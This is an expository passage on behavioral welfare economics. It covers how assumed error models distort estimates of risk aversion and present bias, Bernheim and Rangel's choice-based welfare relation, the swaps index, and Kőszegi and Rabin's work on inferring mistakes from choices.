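Some researchers now compare what people choose with what they considered. *Limited Consideration Sets and Financial Decision Making*, a set of conference slides from 2026, describes investors who face thousands of funds, notice a few because they are salient or familiar, and choose among those. The assets they trade do best relative to the assets they considered when they trade on a Friday, which the slides attribute to more deliberation. Comparisons like this can show whether someone chose poorly among the funds she considered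 or failed to notice better ones, which her trades alone can't show.

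## How much do measured preferences depend on the assumed model of error?

The procedures in the last section produce the same choice every time a person faces the same menu, but real people often change their answers. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 645 people how much money they would accept sooner in place of a later payment, and asked each person two of the questions twice. About 60% of the repeated answers differed from the first ones.

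If someone takes a gamble on Monday and turns down the same gamble on Friday, a fixed utility function can explain both choices only if she is indifferent. Economists therefore usually add random error to the utility function and estimate the two together. Their estimate of what she wants depends on the kind of error they assume.

### From utilities to probabilities

Suppose a person can have $2 for sure or toss a coin for $1 or $5. Economists often give x dollars the utility

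u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln x when r = 1.

Here, a gamble's value is its expected utility, the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The number r measures risk aversion. When r is 0, only the average payoff matters, so she prefers the gamble, which is worth $3, to the $2. As r rises, the risk of ending up with $1 counts for more, and she is indifferent when r is about 1.35. Without error, she would always gamble if her r were lower than that and never if it were higher.

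In the simplest model of error, called a tremble, she knows which option she prefers but picks the other one with some small probability κ. If κ is 0.1, she gambles 90% of the time when r is below 1.35 and 10% of the time when it is above. From how often she gambles, we can infer κ and whether r is above or below 1.35, but nothing more about r.

A tremble is equally likely whether the options are nearly tied or far apart, which seems wrong. The logit choice rule, which machine learning researchers call the Boltzmann rule, makes mistakes rarer when they cost more. It adds a separate random error to the utility of each option, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the type I extreme value distribution, the probability that she picks x is

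P(x) = e^(λU(x)) / (sum of e^(λU(y)) over all available options y).

The number λ measures precision. At λ = 0 she chooses at random, and as λ grows she picks the best option almost every time. With two options, only the difference in utility matters:

P(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(U(x) − U(y)))).

A risk-neutral person with λ = 1 therefore takes our gamble 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 73.1% of the time. AI developers use the same rule in many of the reward models they train on people's comparisons.

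In a random-parameter model, the error affects r itself. She may be a little bolder on one day and more cautious on another, but on each occasion she picks the option that is best for her r at that moment. She gambles whenever that r is below 1.35. If the fluctuations follow a logistic curve,

P(gamble) = 1/(1 + e^(λ(r − 1.35))),

where r is now her typical risk aversion.

In the logit model, a person sometimes picks an option she likes less, whereas in the random-parameter model she always picks the one she prefers at the time. We can't tell which is happening from how often she takes a single gamble.

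### When more risk aversion looks like less

A more risk-averse person should be less likely to gamble. In the logit model, this is true only up to a point. For our coin toss, the difference between the expected utility of the gamble and the utility of $2 is

(0.5 + 0.5 × 5^(1−r) − 2^(1−r))/(1−r).

This is 1 at r = 0, −0.1 at r = 2, −0.135 at r = 3 and −0.110 at r = 5. With λ = 1, the probability of gambling falls from 73.1% to a minimum of 46.6% near r = 3, then climbs back toward one half. If we see someone gamble 47.3% of the time, her r could be about 2.1 or 5. These values describe very different people, since the first would swap the coin toss for about $1.60 and the second for about $1.20. If someone gambles only a quarter of the time, no value of r fits her.

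To see what goes wrong, compare the utilities of the three amounts:

| | $1 | $2 | $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| r = 5 | −0.25 | −0.0156 | −0.0004 |

At r = 5 the difference between $2 and $5 hardly matters to her, and she cares almost entirely about avoiding the $1. But the range of her utility scale has also shrunk from 0.8 to 0.25, while the error has stayed the same size, so the error obscures a clear preference.

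The size of these numbers has no meaning in expected utility theory, because we could multiply all her utilities by ten without changing how she ranks any gamble. Size does matter under the logit rule, because the error it assumes has a fixed size. But we have no good reason to think that one unit of utility is the same for a person with r = 2 as for a person with r = 5.

Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, prove that with this utility function, the problem arises for every pair of gambles in which less risk-averse people prefer one and more risk-averse people prefer the other. It arises in any model that adds independent errors from the same continuous distribution to each option, including the logit rule. It also arises with another popular utility function, which has constant absolute risk aversion.

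Scaling up all the payoffs makes the problem worse, because it lowers the turning point, where the probability starts to rise, toward the r at which the person is indifferent. In our example, writing the payoffs in cents while keeping λ at 1 lowers the turning point from about 3.1 to about 1.5. The estimate of r for anyone who prefers the safe option is then only slightly above 1.35, however cautious she is.

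### Two remedies

Apesteguia and Ballester recommend random-parameter models, which never have this problem. If someone's typical r is higher, her r falls below 1.35 on fewer occasions, so she gambles less often.

Wilcox (2011), in *Stochastically More Risk Averse*, keeps the error in the utilities but changes its scale. His contextual utility model divides the difference in utility between two gambles by the difference between the utilities of the best and worst outcomes in that pair. For our coin toss, the divisor is u(5) − u(1), which is 0.8 at r = 2 and about 0.25 at r = 5, so the error shrinks along with the utilities.

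The table shows how often a person takes the gamble in each model. We set λ to 1 for the logit rule, 0.74 for random parameters and 4 for contextual utility so that a risk-neutral person gambles equally often in all three.

| r | Logit | Random parameter | Contextual utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| 1 | 52.8% | 56.4% | 56.9% |
| 2 | 47.5% | 38.2% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 46.6% | 22.7% | 24.5% |
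| 5 | 47.3% | 6.3% | 14.7% |
| 10 | 48.6% | 0.2% | 12.0% |

Someone who gambles 47.3% of the time has an r of about 1.5 under either remedy, rather than 2.1 or 5. But the remedies give different values of r for very cautious people. Someone who gambles 12% of the time has an r of about 4 with random parameters and about 10 with contextual utility.

Each has other drawbacks. In a random-parameter model, nobody picks a gamble that is worse at every level of r, although people in experiments sometimes do. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest adding a tremble to allow for this. They also show that contextual utility doesn't solve the problem for gambles with more than three possible outcomes. Wilcox reports that in one dataset contextual utility explained choices as well as or better than other models of random choice, and predicted them especially well.

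In practice, economists estimate both λ and r from choices between many pairs of gambles. A larger λ can partly offset the shrinking utilities, so it isn't obvious how much the problem affects real estimates. Apesteguia and Ballester tested this by fitting the logit and random-parameter models, each with a tremble, to 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults. They estimated r at 0.66 with the logit model and 0.75 with the random-parameter model. A coin toss between 100 and 3,850 kroner is worth a sure payment of about 1,060 kroner at the first estimate and about 930 at the second. For the most cautious fifth of the subjects, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, which make the same coin toss worth about 310 and 210 kroner.

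The logit estimate for the cautious group was 1.46 only because λ rose from 0.275 for the whole sample to about 129 for that group. When Apesteguia and Ballester held λ at 0.275, the logit estimate was 0.71, barely higher than for the whole sample. The random-parameter estimate was 1.92.

Apesteguia and Ballester describe the gap as a bias in the logit estimates. Nobody knows the true r of these Danes, so the gap alone can't show which model is wrong. But it goes in the direction their theorem predicts and grows with risk aversion, as they also predicted.

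### Risk aversion and cognitive ability

Several experiments have found that people with lower cognitive ability are more averse to risk. *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Andersson, Holm and colleagues, 2016) argues that this link may come from errors in choosing rather than from tastes.

Most of these experiments used a choice list. Each row offers a safer and a riskier gamble, and the riskier one gets better further down the list. A person typically starts with the safer gamble and switches to the riskier one at some point. The later she switches, the more risk-averse she seems.

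Suppose Ann and Beth have the same tastes, but in each row Beth has a 10% chance of picking the gamble she likes less. On a list of ten rows, Ann takes the safer gamble in the first three. Beth has three chances to err toward risk and seven to err toward safety, so on average she makes 3 × 0.9 + 7 × 0.1 = 3.4 safe choices and looks more risk-averse than Ann. On another ten-row list, where the riskier gambles are less attractive, Ann takes the safer gamble seven times. Beth now averages 7 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 6.6 safe choices and looks less risk-averse than Ann. If people who make errors like Beth's tend to have lower cognitive ability, low ability will appear to go with risk aversion on the first list and with risk-taking on the second.

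Andersson and colleagues gave lists of both types to a large sample of the Danish population and found this reversal. They then estimated risk aversion and noise together. When they assumed that everyone's choices were equally noisy, people with higher ability seemed less risk-averse. This link disappeared when they let noise vary with ability, and the choices of people with higher ability were less noisy.

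The earlier studies fit this account fairly well. Those that found a negative link between ability and risk aversion mostly used lists on which errors make people look cautious. One of them, a study of trainee truck drivers, also included a list with the opposite bias and found a positive link on that list, although it involved losses, which people may treat differently. A study that balanced the direction of this bias across its six lists found no link.

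Some people may also switch near the middle of any list, which, like errors in single rows, would make them look cautious on one list and bold on the other. Either way, the order and range of the questions would affect the measured preference. Andersson and colleagues recommend using several lists with different switching points and letting the amount of noise vary from person to person.

The distinction matters outside the laboratory. People with low cognitive ability are less likely to own shares, even after accounting for wealth and education. If they avoid shares because they dislike risk, there is little reason to change their minds, but if they do so by mistake, clearer financial products might help them. Andersson and colleagues take their results to support the second view. However, the lists measure choices between simple gambles, and people may avoid shares for reasons unrelated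 to risk aversion or errors of this type.

### Impatience and present bias

Economists usually assume that people discount the future exponentially. A payoff x that arrives after t periods is worth

δ^t × u(x),

where δ is a number no greater than 1. Each further period of waiting reduces the value by the same proportion. The quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta model adds a penalty for anything that isn't immediate:

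u(x) if t = 0, and β × δ^t × u(x) if t > 0.

If β is below 1, the person has present bias. In the first reading of the lunch example, the woman gave half weight to everything that wasn't immediate, so she had β = 0.5 and δ = 1.

The two models differ when both payments are delayed by the same amount. Suppose u(x) = x, β = 0.85 and δ = 0.99 a month. Offered $100 now or $110 in a month, she values the later payment at 0.85 × 0.99 × $110 = $92.57 and takes the $100. If the $100 would come in 12 months and the $110 in 13, β and twelve months of discounting apply to both payments, so she compares $100 with 0.99 × $110 = $108.90 and waits for the $110. An exponential discounter never reverses her choice like this.

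Choosing between the logit and random-parameter models makes little difference here. The logit rule can again wrongly predict that very impatient people are more likely to wait, but for the payments in the Danish experiment, this happens only at discount rates of at least 425% a year. Apesteguia and Ballester estimated annual discount rates of 27% with the logit rule and 26% with random parameters.

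Systematic errors are a bigger problem. Suppose that someone discounts exponentially at 4% a month, which is about 39% a year, but finds the calculation hard. When we ask what $100 in the future is worth to her now, she shifts her answer a quarter of the way from the correct value toward a vague middle figure of $60:

| Delay | Correct value | Her answer | Implied annual discount |
|---|---|---|---|
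| 1 month | $96.00 | $87.00 | 81% |
| 12 months | $61.27 | $60.95 | 39% |
| 84 months | $3.24 | $17.43 | 22% |

Her answers vary too little with the length of the delay, so she looks extremely impatient over a month and fairly patient over seven years. Economists call this pattern hyperbolic. A researcher who fits the beta-delta model to her answers will estimate a β below 1, even though the woman has no present bias.

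Noise in how people imagine the future could have a similar effect. According to Woodford (2017), in *Individualistic Welfare Analysis in the Age of Behavioral Science*, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson propose that people base their decisions on noisy mental simulations of what will happen. Someone who knows her simulation is unreliable should give it less weight and rely more on her general expectations. If she would otherwise expect a benefit of zero, and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay t, the right weight on the simulation is 1/(1 + kt), where k is a positive constant. With k = 0.5 a year, a simulated benefit of $100 counts as $67 after one year and $50 after two, even if she cares about the future as much as the present.

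A person who knows she has present bias has a reason to commit herself in advance, whereas someone described by the Gabaix–Laibson theory does not, because she will see the consequences more clearly when the time comes. But a wish to commit is not decisive evidence of present bias, since Enke and colleagues cite experiments in which noise or confusion produced apparent demand for commitment.

### Discounting without delay

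To remove time from the problem, Enke and colleagues asked 500 people to value payments such as "$40 shrunk 6 times", as well as delayed payments such as $40 in 6 months. Each shrinking reduced the payment by 4%, and the subjects knew that they would receive any money from the shrinking questions immediately. The correct value of $40 shrunk 6 times is 0.96⁶ × $40, or about $31. Impatience and temptation give no reason to answer differently, so any other answer is a mistake that could cost the subject money.

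The subjects made the same pattern of errors as in the table above, undervaluing payments that shrank a few times and overvaluing payments that shrank many times. Implied annual impatience fell by 5.6 percentage points with each additional year of real delay, and by 4.8 points, or 86% as much, with each additional 12 steps of shrinking. When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta model to the shrunken payments, they got the correct δ of 0.96 but a β of 0.85. In other contexts, economists would take that β as strong evidence of present bias.

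People who gave low values to shrunken payments also tended to give low values to delayed ones, with a correlation of 0.34 between matching questions. Enke and colleagues also looked for two signs of error, which were doubt about a choice and inconsistent answers. In choices with neither sign, the hyperbolic decline in impatience was only 10% as steep as in the rest, so they infer that errors cause at least 90% of the decline.

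To test the effect of difficulty directly, they wrote the amounts or dates as arithmetic expressions for another 302 people, so that $40 became "$(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)-12". The hyperbolic pattern grew stronger. These people also had only 25 seconds for each list, so we can't separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of time pressure.

Present bias alone could not explain these patterns. If both payments are in the future, β cancels out, and implied impatience should not depend on the length of the wait between them. Yet the decline looked much the same whether the earlier payment was immediate or slightly delayed. Enke and Graeber (2021) had already linked people's uncertainty about their own choices to hyperbolic discounting when all payments are in the future.

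Some present bias may remain. When Enke and colleagues delayed both payments by several months, keeping the gap between them the same, implied annual impatience fell by 3 to 4 percentage points. For shrunken payments, the corresponding change went the other way, so errors of this sort can't explain the fall. Enke and colleagues recommend measuring present bias with this comparison rather than from the overall shape of discounting, which implied a much larger bias.

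Most of the choices about delay were hypothetical. To address this, Enke and colleagues ran a further experiment in which 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers, each valid for only a week. The results were similar, though the delays were no longer than a year. Estimates of present bias also depend on the method. Experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates often find a β close to 1.

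It's also possible that the two tasks share an error that has little to do with discounting. Both used the same kind of choice list, and a subject who switches near the middle of every list would show the hyperbolic pattern in both. This habit would still be a mistake and make the usual estimates of β unreliable, but it might not affect how she saves or borrows.

The results also don't show that all present bias is a mistake in arithmetic. The office workers in Amsterdam who planned on fruit and then took a chocolate bar didn't have to do sums or fill in a list. Enke and colleagues suggest that choices about when to consume things may be just as hard as choices about money, because people still have to combine several considerations into one judgment. They acknowledge that testing this will take new experiments.

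## Can welfare be judged from choices that conflict?

Someone may have to choose for a person while economists still disagree about why her choices conflict. In a 2008 working paper, published as an article in 2009, Bernheim and Rangel proposed a way to judge welfare without explaining the conflict. Roughly, their method is to follow her choices where they agree and leave options unranked where they don't.

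They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options, and d is an ancillary condition, a feature that can change the choice but that the evaluator treats as irrelevant to welfare. Examples are the default, the order of a list and when the person chooses. In the lunch example, X is {fruit, cake} on both occasions, and d is either "a week ahead" or "on the day".

The evaluator then selects a welfare-relevant domain, the set of choices she accepts as evidence of what is good for the person. She might exclude choices he made while confused about his options. Within that domain, the unambiguous choice relation ranks x above y, written x P\* y, if he never chooses y when x is available.

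### Why choice and not an underlying goal?

Most economists who use choices to judge welfare treat them as evidence of something else, such as a person's true objectives. Bernheim and Rangel instead define welfare by the choices themselves, because they doubt that anyone can recover those objectives.

Bernheim (2008), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, illustrates the difficulty with a man who can share a prize equally with a partner or keep it all. He shares it only because keeping it would make him feel guilty. He might be happiest if somebody else gave him the whole prize, but we can't find out by offering him that option, because choosing it would make him feel guilty too. If well-being can depend on how an outcome comes about, even consistent choices may not show what is best for a person.

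Defining welfare by choice avoids this problem but doesn't solve it. If the man always shares, P\* ranks sharing above receiving the whole prize, whether or not he would be happier receiving it all.

### Three results about P\*

P\* never forms a cycle. Suppose it ranked apples above bananas, bananas above cherries and cherries above apples. Offered all three, the person could not choose bananas, because apples would be available, and the same reasoning rules out cherries and apples. But the proof assumes that she always chooses something, and that the domain includes at least one choice from every finite set of options, so this cycle is impossible. Because there are no cycles, every finite set has at least one option with nothing in the set ranked above it, so an evaluator can always recommend something.

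P\* need not be transitive, however. The person in the earlier four-choice example picked a over b, b over c and c over a, but took a from all three. P\* ranks a above b and b above c, but it doesn't rank a against c, because she has chosen each when the other was available. Without her choice from all three, P\* would form a cycle.

The second result, which Bernheim and Rangel prove, is that P\* is the most discerning welfare relation that never overrules a choice in the domain. A relation overrules a choice if it ranks another available option above the one the person chose. A relation that ranks nothing also avoids this, but any relation that ranks a pair P\* leaves unranked will overrule some choice. For example, if another relation ranked tea above coffee and P\* did not, the person must have chosen coffee at least once when tea was available, and the other relation would overrule that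 choice.

An option can count as best under P\* even if the person didn't choose it from that menu. Bernheim and Rangel describe a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever the shop offers only one other flavor, but buys nothing when it offers thirty, so P\* doesn't rank strawberry jam against buying nothing. His choices don't show whether thirty jams overwhelmed him and he would have been better off with the strawberry, or whether he was right to buy nothing.

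The third result connects P\* to the idea that a person contains several "selves". Suppose that every set of options can occur under every ancillary condition, and that under each condition her choices maximize some utility function. We can treat each condition as bringing out a different self. Then x P\* y exactly when every self strictly prefers x to y. If every self prefers x, none will choose y when x is available. Conversely, if no self ever chooses y when x is available, each must choose only x when the options are just x and y, so each strictly prefers x. We can therefore use unanimity among selves as a standard without believing that anyone's brain contains several decision-makers.

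### Dessert and wine

The woman who orders fruit a week ahead but takes cake on the day has a planning self and an eating self that disagree, so P\* doesn't rank fruit against cake. If the menu also lists dry crackers, which she never picks on either occasion, P\* ranks both desserts above them. A colleague ordering for her can use P\* to rule out the crackers, but not to choose between fruit and cake. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, makes the same point about a standard that counts only choices that stay constant across contexts and times. In a similar case, that standard doesn't determine which snack is better.

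P\* can be more informative when there are many options. Experiments have found that mentioning a number can affect how much people will pay for something, a phenomenon called anchoring. Suppose a shopper has $60 to divide between wine and other food, and her choices maximize

ln(F) + d × ln(W),

where F is what she spends on food, W is what she spends on wine, and d lies between 0.5 and 1 depending on the last number she saw. She spends a fraction d/(1 + d) of her money on wine, which is $20 at the lowest anchor and $30 at the highest.

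Every amount from $20 to $30 is her choice at some anchor, so P\* ranks nothing above it. Amounts outside this interval can be improved on. For example, at every anchor she prefers spending $20 on wine to spending $15. The interval shrinks as anchors matter less, and if they had no effect it would be a single point, the ordinary utility-maximizing choice.

The same ambiguity arises when we measure welfare in money. Bernheim gives the example of a man with two football tickets who would sell them for $50 to $60, depending on how the decision is framed. So the tickets are worth between $50 and $60 to him. A policy that provides them benefits him if it costs him less than $50 and harms him if it costs him more than $60. Between those prices, we can't say whether it benefits or harms him.

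### People with present bias

For the beta-delta model, Bernheim and Rangel treat the way a person reaches her decision as the ancillary condition. She may commit to a whole plan at the start or decide in stages, and she correctly foresees what she will do at later stages. If u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the utilities a plan gives her in successive periods, with zero for consuming nothing, define

U = u₁ + β(δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …)

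W = u₁ + βδu₂ + (βδ)²u₃ + …

U is the plan's value to her in the first period. W is its value when the penalty β is applied again for each further period of delay. If every choice counts as evidence, plan A ranks above plan B in P\* exactly when W for plan A is greater than U for plan B.

To see why the test is so strict, suppose β is 0.8 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Plan A gives her a utility of 10 in the third period, and plan B gives her 7 immediately. If she had to commit now, she would choose A, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to her.

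But suppose she can take B now or wait. If she waits, she will choose in the second period between A and an immediate treat worth 8.1. A will be worth only 8 to her then, so she will take the treat. In the first period, the treat is worth only 0.8 × 8.1 = 6.48 to her, so she takes B. Because she chose B when A was available, P\* can't rank A above B. The formula gives the same answer, since W for plan A is 0.8² × 10 = 6.4, which is less than 7. If A gave her 12 instead of 10, W would be 7.68, and no sequence of decisions could lead her to choose B over A.

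Repeated discounting makes the criterion nearly useless over long periods. If β is 0.95 and each period is a day, a benefit 30 days away has a weight of about 0.95 in U but 0.21 in W. Bernheim and Rangel say that in such cases their criterion may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement saving.

The welfare criterion becomes much sharper if we leave out decisions made in stages and count only full commitments. For ordinary budgets, the best plan is then the one with the highest U as evaluated in the first period. Later commitments can't overturn this, because first-period consumption is already fixed by then, so plans that differ in it can be compared only by choices made in that period. If the first period is short, the result is close to the common practice of judging welfare by δ alone.

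### When one choice erases a ranking

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee on 99 mornings and coffee over tea on one. P\* doesn't rank tea and coffee, just as it wouldn't if the person had picked each half the time. Ignoring how often each was chosen seems wasteful.

Bernheim and Rangel consider following the majority of a person's choices but see two problems. First, we can describe ancillary conditions as finely as we like, so there is no single right way to count them. A person with present bias looks ahead to next month's lunch on many days and faces it on only one, so counting days favors her long-run view. But if we count the decisions she actually makes, most of them may be about what to eat now. Second, a rare condition may be the best one for deciding. If someone usually misunderstands his pension options but once has them explained clearly, we should probably give more weight to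 the choice he makes then than to all the others.

These are good reasons not to count choices mechanically, but one drawback of refusing to count them is a very undemanding notion of efficiency. Bernheim and Rangel prove that if every choice is treated as evidence, a competitive market with profit-maximizing firms and no ordinary market failures is efficient almost regardless of how consumers behave. An outcome is efficient in this sense if there is no feasible alternative that everyone would unambiguously choose over it. When people's choices conflict a lot, there are few alternatives that everyone would unambiguously choose.

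Bernheim replies that admitting ambiguity is honest and that the ambiguity sometimes matters less than expected. He describes a study of default contributions to company pension plans, in which employees acted as if opting out of the default were very costly. Theories of default effects differ on whether that cost is real. But only people who opted out incurred it, and for them it was much lower on average, so the welfare estimates hardly depended on which theory was right.

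### Options and conditions

P\* also depends on what we count as part of an option. As we saw, the woman's choices don't conflict if we count the time of choosing as part of the option.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest testing whether a feature belongs to an option by asking whether it stays the same when somebody else makes the decision. A red car is still red if a friend picks it for you, so its color belongs to the option. Suppose a woman chooses cake on the day but a different dessert when she orders in advance, and a colleague now has to order for her. He can't give her "cake that she chose herself on the day". If we describe her options this way, none of her choices can guide him, because she never chose between the desserts that he can give her. To use her choices, we have to treat the time of choosing as an ancillary condition, a circumstance of the choice rather than part of the option.

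How hungry a person is when she eats is part of the option, because it affects the experience of eating, but how hungry she is when she orders food for next week affects only the choice.

This rule makes P\* usable, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to how they choose, and the man with the prize did care. Bernheim acknowledges that evaluators have to assume something about what people care about, and suggests relying partly on asking them. He and Rangel accept that others may draw the line elsewhere, and argue that their method at least shows where the disagreement lies.

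### Preferences that choices conceal

A more serious objection is that P\* may rank options in the wrong order. It did so for Masatlioglu and colleagues' supermarket shopper, who preferred muesli to bran but never saw the muesli when the store had bran. It can also do so for a diner who orders the first acceptable dish on the menu. If soup always comes before salad and both are acceptable, she always orders soup, and P\* ranks it above salad even if she likes salad more.

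Critics conclude that we need a model of how people choose. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has one underlying ranking, which a cognitive process distorts in ways that depend on the circumstances. They show how to recover this ranking when the person settles for something good enough, as the diner does, or makes small errors in assessing her options.

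For example, suppose that on each occasion her errors swap at most one pair of neighboring options in her true ranking. She ranks three options b, a, c on one occasion and a, c, b on another. P\* ranks only a above c, because the two orders disagree about the other pairs. But a, b, c is the only ranking within one swap of both. If our assumption about her errors is right, this is her complete true ranking, even though she gave it on neither occasion.

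Bernheim objects that we can't tell from choices whether we have the right model. In Manzini and Mariotti's version of shortlisting, a person first rules out some categories of options and then picks the one she prefers from the rest. Bernheim points out that we could just as well call the first step her preference and the second a psychological influence. Both versions would predict the same choices, so testing can't show which is right, but they could lead to opposite advice.

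Present bias raises the same problem. The beta-delta model can describe someone who cares about the future but finds immediate rewards hard to resist. It can also describe someone who should discount each further period by βδ but, out of irrational anxiety, gives the more distant future too much weight. Or it can describe a person in whom a patient planner bargains with an impulsive doer, with β as the planner's bargaining power. All three would make the same choices, but what is good for them may differ.

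Bernheim and Rangel can answer the supermarket example by dropping choices in which the shopper overlooked something. However, she overlooks muesli whenever the store has bran, so none of the remaining choices would be between the two. We would have to put both boxes in front of her and ask her to choose. We would also need to know when she overlooks products, which is a fact about her attention and not just her choices.

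So neither approach can rely on choices alone. Rubinstein and Salant's requires an account of how a person's thinking distorts her preferences. Bernheim and Rangel's requires only knowing which choices went wrong, but it usually ranks fewer options. Manzini and Mariotti, quoted by Ferreira, describe what both need beyond choices as a "way to disrespect choice".

### The swaps index

In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) use how often a person makes each choice to produce a complete ranking of the options. For each possible ranking, they count how many of the available options rank above the one she picked in each observed choice. They call these swaps, because those options would have to change places with her choice to make it the best available. The swaps preference is the ranking with the lowest average number of swaps, and the swaps index is that average.

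For the man who chose tea 99 times and coffee once, the swaps preference puts tea first and the index is 0.01. The index also depends on how bad a choice was. Picking the worst of ten options adds nine swaps, while picking the second-best adds one. The Houtman–Maks index treats these mistakes alike because it counts only how many choices we have to drop to make the rest consistent.

The swaps preference can contradict P\*, as an example from Apesteguia and Ballester shows. Here it is with drinks and round numbers:

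| Menu | Choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| tea, coffee | tea | 48 |
| coffee, juice | coffee | 48 |
| tea, coffee, juice | coffee | 2 |
| tea, juice | juice | 2 |

The ranking tea, coffee, juice explains 96 of the 100 choices and needs one swap for each of the other four, so the index is 0.04. Any other ranking needs at least 48 swaps. But this person never chose tea when juice was available, so P\* ranks juice above tea. The swaps preference puts tea above juice, based on 96 choices in which the two were never available together.

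This is reasonable if the four unusual choices were slips and she has a single ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester show that their index recovers a person's true preference under a wide range of models in which choices are partly random. Lu and Netzer extend the index from a finite list of options to ordinary consumer purchases and find that it still recovers the true preference under a monotonicity condition, which only some models of interest satisfy.

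The method is less convincing when choices conflict systematically. Suppose the woman at lunch chooses dessert on the day 80 times and a week ahead 20 times. The method ranks cake above fruit, with an index of 0.2. If the kitchen starts taking most orders in advance and the numbers reverse, the ranking reverses too, although she still chooses as she did before in each situation. The basic version also assumes that she is never indifferent between two options, and it counts every swap equally, however strongly she prefers the option she passed up.

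### Bernheim's revision

By 2016 Bernheim still used P\*, but he justified it differently than in his earlier papers. He no longer defined welfare by choice. Instead, he argued that choices matter because people choosing for themselves are trying to judge what will benefit them, which a policymaker choosing for them also needs to know.

Bernheim distinguishes direct judgments, about things we care about for their own sake, from indirect judgments about how to get them. Suppose a woman likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one that contains apples, because she thinks the yellow box contains bananas and has forgotten that it contains pears. Bernheim would defer to people's direct judgments, such as her ranking of the fruit, and to their correctly informed indirect ones. He would not defer to her choice of box, because it rests on a characterization failure,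 a misunderstanding of which options are available or what they lead to.

The method now has two steps, identifying the choices that deserve deference and then building a welfare ranking from them. Bernheim requires that the ranking contain no cycles, that it put x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available, and that it not imply that any choice that passed the first step could be improved on. He proves that only P\* meets all three requirements. The second means the ranking must include every comparison in P\*, and the third rules out any others, because if P\* doesn't rank x above y, the person chose y at least once when x was available.

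So evidence about how people think, or how happy they say they are, gives us no separate grounds for ranking options in the second step. We can still use it to decide which choices to keep in the first step, and to predict what a person would choose in situations we haven't observed. If the woman at lunch understood what fruit and cake would be like, both when she planned and when she ate, we have to keep both choices, and P\* still doesn't rank the two desserts.

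## Who decides which choices are mistakes?

Bernheim's method starts by setting aside choices that rest on a misunderstanding, but somebody has to decide which choices those are, because the choices alone don't reveal it. Kőszegi and Rabin point out in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* that any pattern of behavior, combined with any claim about which situations are good for a person, is consistent with perfect rationality. Her well-being may depend on the whole menu as well as on the option she chooses, and we see only her choice.

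To adapt one of their examples to the lunch, suppose a woman would be happiest if the kitchen served only fruit, because the sight of cake tempts her. She never asks the kitchen to stop serving cake, because asking would make her feel weak, and when there is cake she takes it. She behaves exactly like someone who prefers cake and feels no temptation. We can't tell the two apart by letting them choose between menus, for the same reason that this failed with the man who shared his prize out of guilt.

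Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) show in *Choices, situations, and happiness* that even unlimited data about people's choices would not settle which ones are mistakes. Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that a dessert is equally good for someone whatever else was on the menu. This assumption about psychology is often reasonable, but choices alone can't confirm it. Since every judgment about welfare needs some assumption of this kind, Kőszegi and Rabin see no reason to insist that people never make mistakes. They prefer to make a modest assumption about what people want, then use choices to infer both their mistakes and the rest of their preferences.

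### Betting on a coin

Their main example is a woman who bets on the next flip of a fair coin. Each bet pays one amount for heads and another for tails:

| Flips she has just seen | Bet she chooses | Bet she turns down |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 for heads, $120 for tails | $120 for heads, $90 for tails |
| Three tails | $120 for heads, $85 for tails | $90 for heads, $120 for tails |
| None | $120 for heads, $90 for tails | $85 for heads, $120 for tails |
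| None | $90 for heads, $120 for tails | $120 for heads, $85 for tails |

After three heads, she turns down a bet worth $105 on average for one worth $102.50. To see why, assume that she maximizes expected utility and that a dollar is worth as much to her after heads as after tails. Let p be the probability she gives to tails. Her choice implies that

p·u(120) + (1 − p)·u(85) > p·u(90) + (1 − p)·u(120),

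which we can rearrange as

p·[u(120) − u(90)] > (1 − p)·[u(120) − u(85)].

If she prefers more money to less, the bracket on the right is larger than the one on the left, so p must be larger than 1 − p. Whatever her attitude to risk, she thinks tails is more likely than heads. By the same argument, she thinks heads is more likely after three tails. This is the gambler's fallacy, the false belief that after a fair coin lands on one side several times in a row, the other side becomes more likely.

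Once we know about this error, we can learn more from her other choices. Suppose that after three heads she prefers a bet that pays 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails to one that pays 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. With a fair coin, both bets give her an even chance of each fruit, but the one she chose pays less of it. She expects tails, though, so she picked the bet she thinks will get her oranges. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that she likes oranges more than apples, although we have never seen her choose between them directly.

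We can also judge which decisions are good for her to face. Suppose she could bet on a new coin instead, with the lower payoff in each bet reduced by a dollar. She has seen no flips of the new coin, so she would choose the bet that pays $120 for heads and $89 for tails. That bet is worth $104.50 on average, $2 more than the one she chooses on the old coin. But if we let her pick the coin, she may pick the old one because she thinks she can predict it.

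In Kőszegi and Rabin's *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Fiona and Giles both value x dollars at √x, but after a fair coin lands heads six times, Fiona thinks the chance of tails is 55%. Unlike Giles, she would then choose $16 for heads and $25 for tails over $25 for heads and $17 for tails. Since heads and tails are equally likely, her choice is the same gamble with $16 in place of $17. An economist who ruled out mistakes might conclude that Fiona's preferences are partly random, even though they are the same as Giles's.

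Someone could still insist that these people just enjoy betting on tails after a run of heads. No choice between bets can refute this explanation, but it invents a strange taste after the fact, and we can't use it to learn about their preferences between apples and oranges. Kőszegi and Rabin reject it because the gambler's fallacy is more plausible and also explains behavior in other settings.

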